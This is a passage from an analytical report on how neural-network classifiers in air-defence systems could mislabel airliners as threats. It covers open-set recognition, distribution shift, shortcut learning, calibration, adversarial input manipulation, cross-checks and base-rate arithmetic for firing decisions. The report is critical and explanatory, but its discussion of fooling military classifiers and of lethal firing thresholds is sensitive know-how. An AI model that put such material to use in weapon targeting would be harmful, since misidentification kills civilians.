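| Study | Data | Classes | Test condition | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Measured range profiles | 5 airliner types | Jamming settings seen in training | 97.3% |
| | | | New jamming settings | 89.0% |
| | Simulated range profiles | 6 military types | Jamming settings seen in training | 97.2% |
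| | | | New jamming settings | 84.3% |
| Bhutia and colleagues | Simulated flight paths and echo strengths | 8, including airliner, bomber and missile | Small neural network alone | 81% |
| | | | Three classifiers combined over time | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | Satellite radar images | 6 airliner types | 150 training images per type | 90.7% |
| | | | 10 training images per type | 63.5% |

The 97.3% result is the closest to operational conditions because it comes from 5,661 profiles of real aircraft. The jamming in these tests copies slices of the radar's own pulse and sends them back, which fills the range profile with false peaks. Sun and colleagues probably added the jamming by computer, since every jamming setting has the same number of profiles. When they changed the timing of the jamming but not its type, the error rate on the measured data rose from under 3% to 11%. Zhao and colleagues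 note that most earlier work on range profiles assumed little or no jamming.

Sun and colleagues' measured dataset contains only civil aircraft, such as the Boeing 737 and the A320, and their simulated dataset contains only military aircraft, such as the F-16 and the Tu-160 bomber. The tests therefore could not measure how often a network would confuse an airliner with a fighter, a mistake that would matter to an air-defence crew. They did count confusing an A319 with an A320 as an error, although it would not matter to the crew.

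Bhutia and colleagues put airliners, bombers, fighters and missiles into one test, and the classifiers often confused airliners with bombers. The simulation made this likely because it gave both classes the same range of speeds, 75 to 105 metres a second, and the same range of turn rates. Real airliners cruise at more than twice those speeds, and Iran Air 655 was flying at about 195 metres a second while still climbing. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about how easily a network would confuse the two in practice.

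When the evidence was unclear, the combined method could answer "bomber or airliner", and the researchers counted this as correct in the 88% figure if the aircraft was either one. They argue, reasonably, that an uncertain answer is better for a pilot than a wrong one, but a crew told "bomber or airliner" still doesn't know whether it is looking at an airliner. The method classified more than 95% of missiles and small drones correctly and steadily from the first second, but it took until between the second and tenth seconds to reach a stable correct answer for airliners. Each simulated encounter had a single target, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not model deception.

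The satellite images are the least relevant to air defence, since a battery's radar doesn't look down at aircraft at an airport. The results still show how much accuracy depends on the supply of labelled examples, and that it can differ widely between aircraft types. Wang and colleagues reported 87% accuracy overall with 110 training images per type, but 64% for the Airbus A220 and 99% for the A330.

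Some direct evidence indicates that tests on simulated data overstate a classifier's accuracy. Bi and colleagues gave several methods 20 labelled range profiles per aircraft type. A support vector machine, an older kind of learned classifier, got 98% right on simulated profiles and 84% on measured ones. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model that received the profiles as text, fell from 86% to 57%. The measured profiles also came from a different radar band and varied more in viewing angle, so simulation does not account for the whole gap. Still, accuracy on simulated aircraft alone is a poor basis for predicting accuracy in the field.

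All of these networks classify aircraft without identifying whose they are. None received a transponder reply or a flight plan, the information that could most easily have saved the airliners shot down by mistake. The studies also did not compare the classifiers with trained operators who had the same data, so the results cannot show whether a network would have done better than the crew of the Vincennes.

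### Learned classifiers in air defence

Most public evidence of use comes from manufacturers and the ministries that support them. Intelic has a 30-million-euro contract with the Dutch Defence Ministry to upgrade air defences, and Ukrainian forces are beginning to use its command-and-control software, according to Military Times. That software links drones and sensors from different makers, so soldiers who use it may not yet rely on image recognition to confirm targets. In May 2026, Intelic agreed with the Ukrainian company TAF Industries to combine its software with TAF's drones and make them more autonomous, LB.ua reported.

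Another Ukrainian company, VARTA, was running final trials of an interceptor drone called Dozor AI in 2025. Mezha's *Компанія VARTA тестує автономні дрони-перехоплювачі з системою штучного інтелекту* relayed the developers' claims that the drone detects, identifies and pursues targets with onboard software, even under heavy jamming. VARTA planned to let one operator control five to seven of them. Mezha's account is based on a video from the company's own channel and gives no error rate.

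"AI" in such announcements can refer to quite different jobs. Korthals Altes said that most of these systems use AI inside the drone to hit a target, and that it can also help a commander decide whether to fire. Software that steers an interceptor only has to track an object that someone has already chosen, and if it fails, the interceptor usually misses. Software that classifies the object affects the choice of target, so its errors can send a well-aimed weapon at the wrong aircraft.

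A trial in France in October 2025 shows how easily guidance and identification can be confused. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, cited in tv3.lt's *NATO ir Ukraina išbandė naują ginklą prieš Rusijos bombas*, teams tested a radar, AI-based software and an interceptor drone in difficult weather as a defence against Russian glide bombs. The radar found and tracked a simulated target, and the software helped the interceptor reach it along a path calculated in advance. This is evidence that AI was used in guidance, but it does not establish that a neural network identified the target.

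Much less is publicly known about the large missile systems that can reach an airliner at cruising height. Their makers and users rarely disclose which parts of the identification software follow written rules and which were trained on data. Outsiders cannot infer this from a system's age, because armed forces update the software of old systems.

No government or official inquiry is publicly known to have traced the shooting down of an aircraft to a neural network's wrong label, but this is weak evidence that it has not happened. The "technical faults" that President Putin mentioned after the loss of Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 could include a classifier's error. Armed forces also have little reason to announce that an interceptor has destroyed one of their own drones. To trace an error to the network, an investigator would need records as complete as the Aegis tapes, the exact version of the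 network and the scores it produced.

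## How an airliner can be labelled a threat

A neural network can label an airliner a missile or a fighter even if the radar works and the software has no bugs. The cause may be the classes its developers chose, the training examples they collected, or conditions they didn't foresee. No armed force is known to have published how often its classifiers make this mistake. Researchers have measured the underlying weaknesses in related tasks, mostly with simulated aircraft, small drones and ground vehicles in radar images. Their results show how badly a classifier can fail, but not how often one would mislabel an airliner.

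### Classes missing from the training data

If a network's only classes are missile, drone and fighter, every label it can give an airliner is wrong. Adding an "airliner" class could correct this, but developers would also need examples of everything else that might fly past a battery, including air ambulances, weather balloons and newly released drones. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, wrote that existing target-recognition software assumed the same classes in training and in use, and performed poorly on new ones.

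An aircraft type missing from the training data does not always get a dangerous label. *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021) reports that software could match an unfamiliar drone to a similar model in its database. Similarly, a network might label a new airliner as an older type, which would harm nobody. The danger comes when nothing in the training data resembles the object, or when the closest match is a military aircraft.

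Open-set recognition lets a classifier label unfamiliar objects "unknown". The classifier must still label familiar objects correctly, but setting it to reject more unfamiliar objects also makes it reject more familiar ones.

Zhao and colleagues applied an established method called OpenMax to range profiles of simulated aircraft. The network turns each profile into a list of numbers, which serve as coordinates in a space with many dimensions. OpenMax finds the centre of each known class and calculates how far from it correctly labelled examples normally lie. If a new profile lies unusually far from a class's centre, OpenMax moves part of that class's raw score to an extra class, "unknown".

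In the earlier example, raw scores of 4 for missile, 1 for drone and 0 for fighter gave missile a confidence score of 0.94. If the object were far enough from the missiles in the training data, OpenMax might cut the missile score from 4 to 0.4 and move the other 3.6 to "unknown". With the drone and fighter scores unchanged, the confidence scores would then be 0.88 for unknown, 0.07 for drone, 0.04 for missile and 0.02 for fighter.

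Zhao and colleagues trained their network on nine aircraft types and held back three. Under jamming, it accepted 99.75% of profiles from the known types. Its AUROC, a standard measure of how well a method separates known from unknown objects, was 90.5%. Given one known and one unknown profile picked at random, the method would rate the unknown one as less familiar about nine times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. This is a good result, but Zhao and colleagues do not report what share of unknown aircraft the method rejected. A threshold that accepts nearly every known aircraft may also accept many unknown ones.

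Results for drones are much worse. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated echoes of mobile-phone signals from drones and birds. They trained networks on four classes and held back a racing drone and a six-rotor drone. Their own method labelled 91% of the known objects correctly, but its AUROC for spotting the two unknown drones was only 56%, and the alternatives scored between 45% and 51%. They put more weight on the finding that the network's internal numbers grouped the unknown drones neatly by type. That would help an analyst catalogue new drones, but a crew first needs to be told that the object is unfamiliar.

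Better accuracy on known targets may help a network reject unknown ones. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reports that methods that labelled known targets in radar images well also tended to reject unknown ones well. But in one of Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's tests, a network that labelled 94% of known objects correctly had an AUROC of 25%, worse than guessing, while one that labelled 73% correctly reached 47%.

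Choosing the threshold for rejection is also difficult. According to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), the right threshold varies considerably with the number and type of unknown classes, which nobody knows in advance. In *TriScore* (2026), the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, also accepted about half of the unfamiliar ones on average, even on public collections of ordinary images.

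Unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones are the hardest to reject. In *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures*, Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2022), who include engineers from the radar manufacturer Thales, contrast the task of separating aircraft from rain, which are very different, with the task of separating one aircraft from another. The second task is harder for a surveillance radar with a rotating antenna. The antenna must keep turning to update the whole picture, so the radar can send only a few pulses in each direction and gets a coarse signature.

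Even a correct label of "unknown" protects an airliner only if the crew treats it as a reason to investigate further. The crew of the Vincennes first labelled Iran Air 655 "unknown, assumed enemy".

### Conditions that differ from training

A network can also fail on an aircraft type that its developers included in the training data. This can happen under distribution shift, when the data a classifier receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. Training reinforces any pattern that helps classify the examples, and some of those patterns may stop working when conditions change.

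Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from above at four angles, to measure how viewing angle affects accuracy. Networks trained at a single angle labelled 83% to 89% of images correctly at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Covering more angles did not help when the total number of training images stayed the same, because each angle then had fewer images.

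Another of Shaya's experiments is closer to the problem of the late airliner. He trained networks with images of 30 vehicle types at the angle he would test, but with images of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. The networks labelled 9% of the test images of those ten types correctly, compared with 22% when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle. They labelled nearly 90% of the images as one of the other 30 types, whereas random guessing would have done so for 75%. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had learned to treat the look of the angle as a clue to the type.

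The same could happen with aircraft. Suppose developers record most airliners at cruising height and most fighters flying low. An airliner that has just cleared a ridge is low and close, so its echo may share features with the recorded fighters that the recorded airliners lack. Nobody has published this test for aircraft, and Shaya's work is a single-author preprint about ground vehicles. Still, developers could easily check for the problem by counting the examples of each class at each height and angle.

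Shaya also proposes a remedy that doesn't require a better network. The software compares the current viewing angle with the nearest training angle for each possible class and refers the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A battery could do something similar, since a track's direction of flight roughly indicates the angle from which the radar views the aircraft, but referral takes time.

Jamming causes another kind of shift. When Sun and colleagues changed the timing of the jamming, their network's accuracy on measured profiles fell to 89%, while five competing networks fell from between 88% and 95% at the familiar settings to between 72% and 82%. Their network did better partly because they also gave it a calculation of how the current jamming would distort the echo of a single point. Without that calculation, its accuracy at the new settings was 85%. The calculation is only right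 if the radar measures the jamming correctly, so it may be less useful against a type of jamming that the designers did not foresee.

There are fewer public measurements of other shifts, but their causes are easy to understand. Rain can add echoes, and a damaged antenna can weaken the echo from an aircraft. A misaligned launcher, like the one Iran blamed for the shootdown near Tehran, gives software false positions and directions of flight. If controllers move an approach route, as they did before soldiers fired near Beit El, airliners turn and descend where none did in the training data. The training data may also misrepresent ordinary flight, as when Bhutia and colleagues simulated unrealistically slow airliners.

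Developers can reduce these gaps by collecting more varied recordings, but wartime recordings are the hardest to collect. Bauw and colleagues write that even a few thousand labelled detections from real radars would be hard to obtain in the radar industry. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton cites Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at a United Nations institute, who argued that real battlefield data will always vary more than the sample used to build and test a system. Simulation can fill some gaps, but only for conditions that developers anticipate.

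If developers divide their recordings at random into training and test sets, almost identical views of one aircraft can end up in both, and the test will overstate the network's accuracy. Developers can get a lower but more useful figure by keeping all the recordings from one condition, such as one airport, one month or one type of jamming, out of the training set and testing on those.

### Shortcuts in the training data

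Sometimes a network gets the right answer for a reason that has nothing to do with the object, which researchers call shortcut learning. It happens because training adjusts the network to use anything that separates the classes in the examples, and the developers may not notice that the classes also differ in background, sensor or recording date.

The clearest evidence comes from radar images of vehicles. MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s, shows ten types of military vehicle, and good networks label about 99% of its test images correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a border 16 pixels wide. The border contained no part of the vehicle, but the network still labelled 73% of the images correctly, against 10% for guessing.

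He repeated the test with smaller blanked areas and with a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types.

| What the network received | MSTAR, 10 types | Newer collection, familiar scenes | Newer collection, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 74.9% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

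For the last column, Shaya trained the networks on simple scenes such as bare soil and tested them in a factory area, a city and woodland. The network given whole images was 96.8% accurate on further images from the simple scenes. In the new scenes it was less accurate than a network given only the vehicle, so the background was now leading it to wrong answers. But that second network also got more than two thirds wrong, so reliance on the background explains only part of the failure.

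Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks relied on the background of MSTAR images. They replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the background with noise, separately and in combination, and used the changes in the correct class's score to calculate each region's share of the total effect. The background contributed between 27% and 50%, depending on the network. All the scenes were flat grassland, but differences in the height or wetness of the plants can change the radar echo, and those differences happened to coincide with particular vehicles.

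Li and colleagues then varied the brightness of the background at random so that it no longer indicated the vehicle type. The networks relied on the background less, but the large ones still used its texture. Using a bigger network trained on more radar data did not solve the problem either. Shaya tested one pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and it was four to six percentage points better than his standard network at naming vehicles it could not see.

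A radar pointed up at an aircraft receives less background than one pointed down at a field, so these figures may exaggerate the danger for air defence. But a network trained on aircraft data can learn other shortcuts. If developers put measured airliners and simulated fighters into one training set, the network can separate them by the small differences between measured and simulated data. It would do very well in tests, but in use every echo is measured, so it would tend to label real fighters as airliners. The opposite error could happen if the developers recorded fighters with a noisy radar and airliners with a clean one, since the network could then label an airliner with a noisy echo as a fighter.

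Shaya's test suits this problem well. Developers could give a network only the parts of each range profile in front of and behind the aircraft. If the network can still identify the aircraft, the data contain clues that don't come from the aircraft itself. Developers would then have to collect data on every class with the same equipment in the same places, which is expensive but more reliable than correcting the network afterwards.

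### Misleading confidence scores

A wrong label would do less harm if it always came with a low confidence score, because the crew would know to doubt it. This requires the classifier to be calibrated, so that its scores match how often it is right. If 1,000 labels have an average score of 0.90 and only 850 are right, the classifier is overconfident by five percentage points on those labels.

Ordinary training tends to make a neural network overconfident. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, keeps falling as the correct label's score approaches 1, so training keeps raising the scores even after the network labels every training example correctly. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues measured an average gap of about 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in one large network that sorted pictures into 100 classes.

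A simple correction reduced the gap to less than two points. It divides all the raw scores by a single number, chosen using labelled examples kept out of training. Dividing the earlier scores of 4, 1 and 0 by 2, for instance, gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence score for missile drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The label is still "missile", so the correction can make the confidence score more accurate but cannot fix a wrong label.

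The correction suits the conditions in which the developers chose the number. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that calibration and accuracy both got worse as they distorted test images more. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks was one of the more robust methods, but it did not remove the problem.

Sun and colleagues' accuracy figures can illustrate what this could mean for radar. Suppose their network's confidence scores averaged 0.97 at both the familiar jamming settings and the new ones. At the new settings, a crew would expect three wrong labels in 100 and get 11. Under the same assumption, Shaya's change of scene would produce 77 wrong labels in 100, with scores still at about 0.97. Neither study measured confidence scores, so the real gaps could be smaller. Shaya warns of "confident" misidentifications, but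 he showed only that the labels were wrong.

The best remedy is to keep checking the scores where the system is in use. Airliners make this easier because they broadcast their identities. A battery near a working airport could run its classifier on every scheduled flight and record how many it labels as threats, and with what scores. The crew would then know the error rate for airliners in the current weather and with the radar in its current state. They would have no such regular check for hostile aircraft, and the test flights would stop once the authorities closed the airspace. An average can also hide a rare problem, since a classifier may be well calibrated for airliners as a whole but badly overconfident about those that take off late and turn sharply.

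### Inputs altered by an adversary

An enemy can also cause a misidentification by altering a classifier's input. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe experiments in which slight changes to pictures made networks label a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. People would still have recognised the bus in the altered picture. A network's output depends on thousands of input numbers, and tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the score it gives a label.

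Such effects also occur outside stored pictures. Amoroso and colleagues describe another experiment in which researchers altered the lighting on a real stop sign in a way people could hardly notice, and a system read it as a speed limit. Li and colleagues cite research in which small changes to a target's radar signature affected networks that label radar images.

How far this applies to an air-defence radar is much less certain. Someone altering a stored image controls every number in it, but an enemy altering a radar echo has to do so through the air, on a moving aircraft, without knowing exactly how the radar will process the signal. Small changes in the aircraft's angle also alter its range profile, which could spoil a carefully prepared deception. But armed forces have long experience of sending false echoes to radars, and an ordinary jammer doesn't need such precision to make a classifier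 less accurate.

An attacker would usually rather disguise a missile as an airliner than the reverse, so the danger to real airliners is mostly indirect. An air-defence crew that fears such disguises may distrust an airliner's radar echo, just as it might already distrust a civil transponder code.

Amoroso and colleagues wrote that no software patch could remove the weakness, because it comes from the way these networks learn. Developers can train a network on altered examples, but this helps mainly against similar alterations. They can also protect the training data, because an enemy who corrupts it can build errors into the network before anyone uses it. A more general defence is to compare the network's label with evidence from a different kind of source, so that an enemy would have to deceive both the network and the other source.

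### Checks against other sources

Transponder replies and flight plans do not depend on the shape of a radar echo, so software can use them to correct a classifier that has misidentified an aircraft from its echo. If a network gives the late airliner a score of 0.91 for "fighter", other software can look up its civil code, compare its position with the airport's list of departures and check whether another radar tracked it from the runway. An attacker can copy a code, but it is far harder to fake a civil airport take-off that another radar has recorded. A battery's software could therefore withhold the label "hostile" whenever two of these sources match the track to a scheduled flight, and alert the operator that they conflict with the classifier.

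How much a second source helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of airliners and the check against civil flights fails for 2%. If the failures are independent, both happen for 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of airliners, or one in 1,000. If a single cause makes both fail for 1% of airliners, the combined failure rate is at least one in 100, ten times as high, even though each source's own error rate is unchanged.

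A single cause can often make several identification checks fail together. A thunderstorm can delay take-off so that the flight no longer matches its plan, then force the pilot out of the agreed corridor and fill the radar with echoes from rain. A misaligned radar gives the wrong position to both the classifier and the software that looks for a matching flight. Two networks trained on the same recordings will lack the same examples, so their agreement adds little evidence. Jamming may distort the echo and cut the data link to headquarters, and if it also blocks satellite navigation, the airliner stops broadcasting its position.

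A crew can also lack checks when it most needs them. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. According to Brookings, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the full picture of the airspace. IFF also failed, either on the aircraft or at the battery. A working link or a valid reply might have prevented the shooting. Equipment is more likely to be late in the first days of a war, when crews also have the most reason to expect an attack. The Patriot classified targets by written rules, so the case shows how cross-checks can fail but is not evidence about neural networks.

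Software can make this weakness less dangerous by distinguishing a check that was never made from one that found no match. If the link to the airport is down, the display should show that nobody has checked the track against the flight list. If it showed the same blank for both cases, a failed link would count as evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner.

### How human and machine errors differ

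People also mistake airliners for threats, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so a network does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. If a network mislabelled one airliner in 200 and trained crews mislabelled one in 100 under the same conditions, that would be a strong reason to use the network. No known public study has compared how well networks and crews tell airliners from military aircraft.

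An average also leaves out which airliners are affected. Over 2,000 flights, this imaginary network would mislabel ten and the crews 20. If the crews' errors are scattered, no flight is at much greater risk than another. But the network's ten errors might all involve the same evening departure, which turns sharply after take-off. That flight's risk would then be far higher than the average of one in 200. Every battery with the same version of the software would probably make the same error in similar conditions, so asking the next battery would not give a real second opinion. In 1988, asking another ship could have given one, because the captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft harmless.

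Human errors are not always independent either. On board the Vincennes, most of the team soon believed one man's mistaken report of an F-14. An intelligence warning about the holiday weekend would not have changed a network's reading of the aircraft's height. Once developers have corrected an error in a network, they can update every copy, while an armed force has to retrain its operators one by one and may lose the lesson when they leave.

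Amoroso and colleagues point out that a human operator would never take the altered picture of a bus for an ostrich, and they see this as a reason to keep people involved. The argument is strong for camera images but much weaker for range profiles, because an operator looking at a line of 80 peaks cannot tell at a glance that the label "fighter" is absurd. An analyst might also make some of the same errors as a network. *MTSGL* (2025) describes a network that labelled a two-engined aircraft in a radar image as a similar type with four engines. The network's reconstruction of the aircraft's structure also had four engines.

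A useful trial would give crews and networks the same tracks, supporting data and deadline. It would include many late departures, diversions and faulty transponders, and record which airliners each mislabelled as well as how many. If the crews and the network mislabelled different flights, each could catch some of the other's errors. But putting a person in charge of the network would add little protection for flights that both mislabelled, even if both had low error rates.

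## Why a low error rate can still produce wrong shots

When a classifier labels a track as a missile, the crew needs to know how likely the label is to be right. This depends on the classifier's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are threats. When threats are rare, even a very accurate classifier can raise most of its alarms over harmless aircraft, because there are so many more of them to misclassify.

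### How many alarms are real

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the error rates. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which deals with systems that flag people as suspects, gives it in this form:

$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

Here π is the base rate, s is the share of threats that set off an alarm, and q is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless aircraft that set one off.

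The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the American Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas that Patriot protected during 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or single flights, in the same period. The base rate of missiles was therefore 9 ÷ 41,009, or about 0.02%. The board's public summary gives no error rates for Patriot's software, so the rates in the following example are invented.

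Suppose a classifier detects 99% of missiles and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of friendly sorties. Over nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, it would raise about nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so only about 18% of its alarms would be true. Its developer could still truthfully advertise it as 99.9% accurate on friendly aircraft. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would raise about four false alarms, and 68% of its alarms would be true.

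Developers can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the classifier labels something a threat, but the classifier then misses more threats. If the tenfold improvement reduced detection from 99% to 90%, the crew could expect to miss about one of the nine missiles.

The same classifier would have looked excellent in the Iran war of 2026. Four days after the war began, General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said that Iran had fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones, according to NDTV's *Iran Ballistic Missile Launches Drop 86% Since War Began*. American and allied forces were also flying many missions by then, and Anews' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports 10,000 sorties over 38 days.

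| Threats and harmless flights | Invented false-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 2003: 9 and 41,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 41 | 18% |
| Iraq 2003: 9 and 41,000 | 0.01% | 9 | 4 | 68% |
| Iran war 2026: 2,500 and 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,475 | 10 | 99.6% |

The 2026 figures are rough. They combine weapons from the first few days with sorties from 38 days and leave out civil flights, and no single battery saw all of this traffic. But the base rate they give is about 900 times higher than in 2003, a difference far too large for these gaps to explain.

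The 2003 record is better than the first invented example. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. So 82% of the engagements were against real threats, and about one sortie in 20,000 ended in a wrong shot. These figures count only shots, and crews may have dismissed other false alarms.

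An error rate also means little unless its unit is clear, such as errors per sortie or per observation. Patriot had about 60 fire units in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board noted that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times (41,000 sorties × 60 units is about 2.5 million). A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per sortie gives 41 false alarms, but 0.1% per observation could give about 2,500. A buyer who mistakes a manufacturer's per-observation rate for a per-sortie rate could therefore underestimate the number of false alarms sixtyfold.

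Computer-security researchers have the same difficulty with software that detects intruders on a network. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, and that few reached one in 1,000. He wants analysts to study false alarms as closely as real attacks. Air defence would benefit from the same practice, because false alarms that crews dismissed in time are evidence of how a wrong shot could happen.

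### When firing costs less than waiting

A crew that knows 18% of its alarms are real still has to decide whether to fire. Let p be the probability that the track is a threat, W the cost of a wrong shot and M the cost of a missed threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Firing therefore costs less when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

Suppose a missed threat would kill all 300 people aboard a ship, and the crew weighs only lives. If the crew thinks the only harmless possibility is a two-seat jet, the threshold probability for firing is 2 ÷ 302, or 0.7%. If it thinks the only harmless possibility is an airliner with 290 people aboard, as Iran Air 655 had, the threshold is 290 ÷ 590, or 49%. With the same evidence and an 18% probability of a threat, the crew would fire in the first case and hold fire in the second.

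If an alarm is false, the crew may not know what type of aircraft set it off. Suppose one in ten harmless aircraft that set off an alarm is an airliner and the rest are two-seat jets. A wrong shot then kills an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 290 = 30.8 people, and the threshold for firing is about 9%. A crew that followed this rule through all 50 alarms in the first example would shoot at about four airliners. The rule permits this because nine missed missiles would kill 2,700 people. That it permits shooting at four airliners is a good reason not to treat it as a complete account of what a crew ought to do.

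The threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that a missed threat kills everyone. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 of its crew. In 2026 an Iranian drone evaded American defences in Kuwait and killed six soldiers, according to an Army inquiry reported in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026).

| Deaths if the threat gets through | Threshold if the alternative is a two-seat jet | Threshold if the alternative is an airliner with 290 aboard |
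|---|---|---|
| 300, everyone on the ship | 0.7% | 49% |
| 37, as on USS Stark | 5% | 89% |
| 6, as in Kuwait | 25% | 98% |

A captain can reasonably fear worse losses than these past ones. But if a crew expected losses on that scale and considered only the number of lives at stake, it would need to be nearly certain that an aircraft was hostile before firing at what might be an airliner.

The model also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Suppose a second, independent check confirms 99% of real threats and clears 95% of false alarms. Nearly all nine true alarms would remain, but only about two of the 41 false ones, so the share of real alarms would rise from 18% to 81%. The check has to finish while the crew can still shoot, and it helps much less if it tends to fail on the same aircraft as the classifier.

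The model also leaves out other factors that are harder to put into numbers. An interceptor can miss, a threat may be heading somewhere else, and shooting down an airliner can widen a war. The model also gives equal weight to a passenger's life and a sailor's life, although the passenger has no part in the fighting and the sailor's own shipmates are making the decision.

Finally, the crew has to put the right probability into the formula, and a network's confidence score may be badly wrong even if it was well calibrated in testing. Suppose developers trained a network on equal numbers of missiles and harmless aircraft, and it gives a track a score of 0.94 for "missile". The odds are 0.94 to 0.06, or about 16 to 1, but only if half of all tracks are missiles. With one missile for every 4,556 harmless flights, as in 2003, the odds fall to 16 ÷ 4,556, which is a probability of about 0.3%. Software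 can easily make this correction if someone supplies the current base rate, but in a war that rate is partly a guess about what the enemy will do.

### Expecting a heavy attack

A crew that expects many missiles will fire on weaker evidence because it starts with a higher probability of a threat. The threshold for firing stays the same at W/(W+M), where W is the harm from a wrong shot and M is the harm from a missed missile. Fear of a more destructive attack lowers the threshold because it raises M. In 2003 the coalition was worried about chemical warheads.

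In the first invented example, an alarm is 990 times as likely for a missile as for a harmless aircraft (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so it multiplies the odds of a threat by 990. A crew that expects one missile for every four harmless aircraft would raise its odds from 1:4 to 990:4 and think itself 99.6% sure, far above even the 49% threshold for an airliner. If there are really 4,556 harmless aircraft for every missile, the correct probability is 18%, and about four in five of the tracks the crew feels sure about are harmless.

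Patriot units went to Iraq prepared for heavy missile attacks, according to Brookings, but the coalition quickly gained control of the air and filled it with its own aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software were "a poor match" for these conditions. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, and crews could not undo that training when the expected missiles did not come. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the campaign.

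The board wanted operators to have more control, but it also said heavy missile attacks would require the kind of automation Patriot had. It expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft in the air at the same time. A fixed setting suited to mostly missiles would therefore be wrong for mostly aircraft, and vice versa. Headquarters could do better by counting launches and sorties every day and changing the settings as the ratio changed, though an enemy could exploit this by holding back its missiles and then firing them all at once.

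Even a correct expectation of heavy attack can mislead a crew that applies it to the wrong kind of aircraft. On 2 March 2026, during Iranian missile and drone attacks on Kuwait, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members ejected safely. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relayed The Wall Street Journal's account that the Kuwaitis were on the highest alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. The Journal's sources blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, and *US F-15E pilot shot down above Iran had survived earlier downing* (Aydogan, 2026) relayed a separate report that also blamed him. The American military command attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. Threats were common over Kuwait that morning, but most of the fast jets there were probably friendly, given the scale of American flying.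 The relevant base rate was the share of fast jets that were hostile, which was probably far lower than the hostile share of all objects in the sky.

Experiments on people support this. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016), students pressed a key for one picture of a military robot, the target, and held back for another. They knew beforehand how common the target would be. As the target's share rose from 50% to 95%, the students responded faster and wrongly pressed the key more often. In an earlier study by Wilson's group, with simulated firearms, friendly fire was about as common with 11% foes as with 50%, but much more common with 89%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people check less once responding is usually right.

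Uncertainty and warnings can have a similar effect. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel were more inclined to shoot when the targets were unclear. In *Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game*, a small group of police trainers wrongly shot more friendly targets of the type that a radio message had described as presumably hostile. None of these experiments used radar tracks or an air-defence crew, so they support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence about its size.

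### What a clean test proves

An armed force might reasonably demand fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 sorties, which would mean an average of 0.4 in a month like that of the Iraq war. Showing that a classifier meets this standard takes far more trials than testers might expect.

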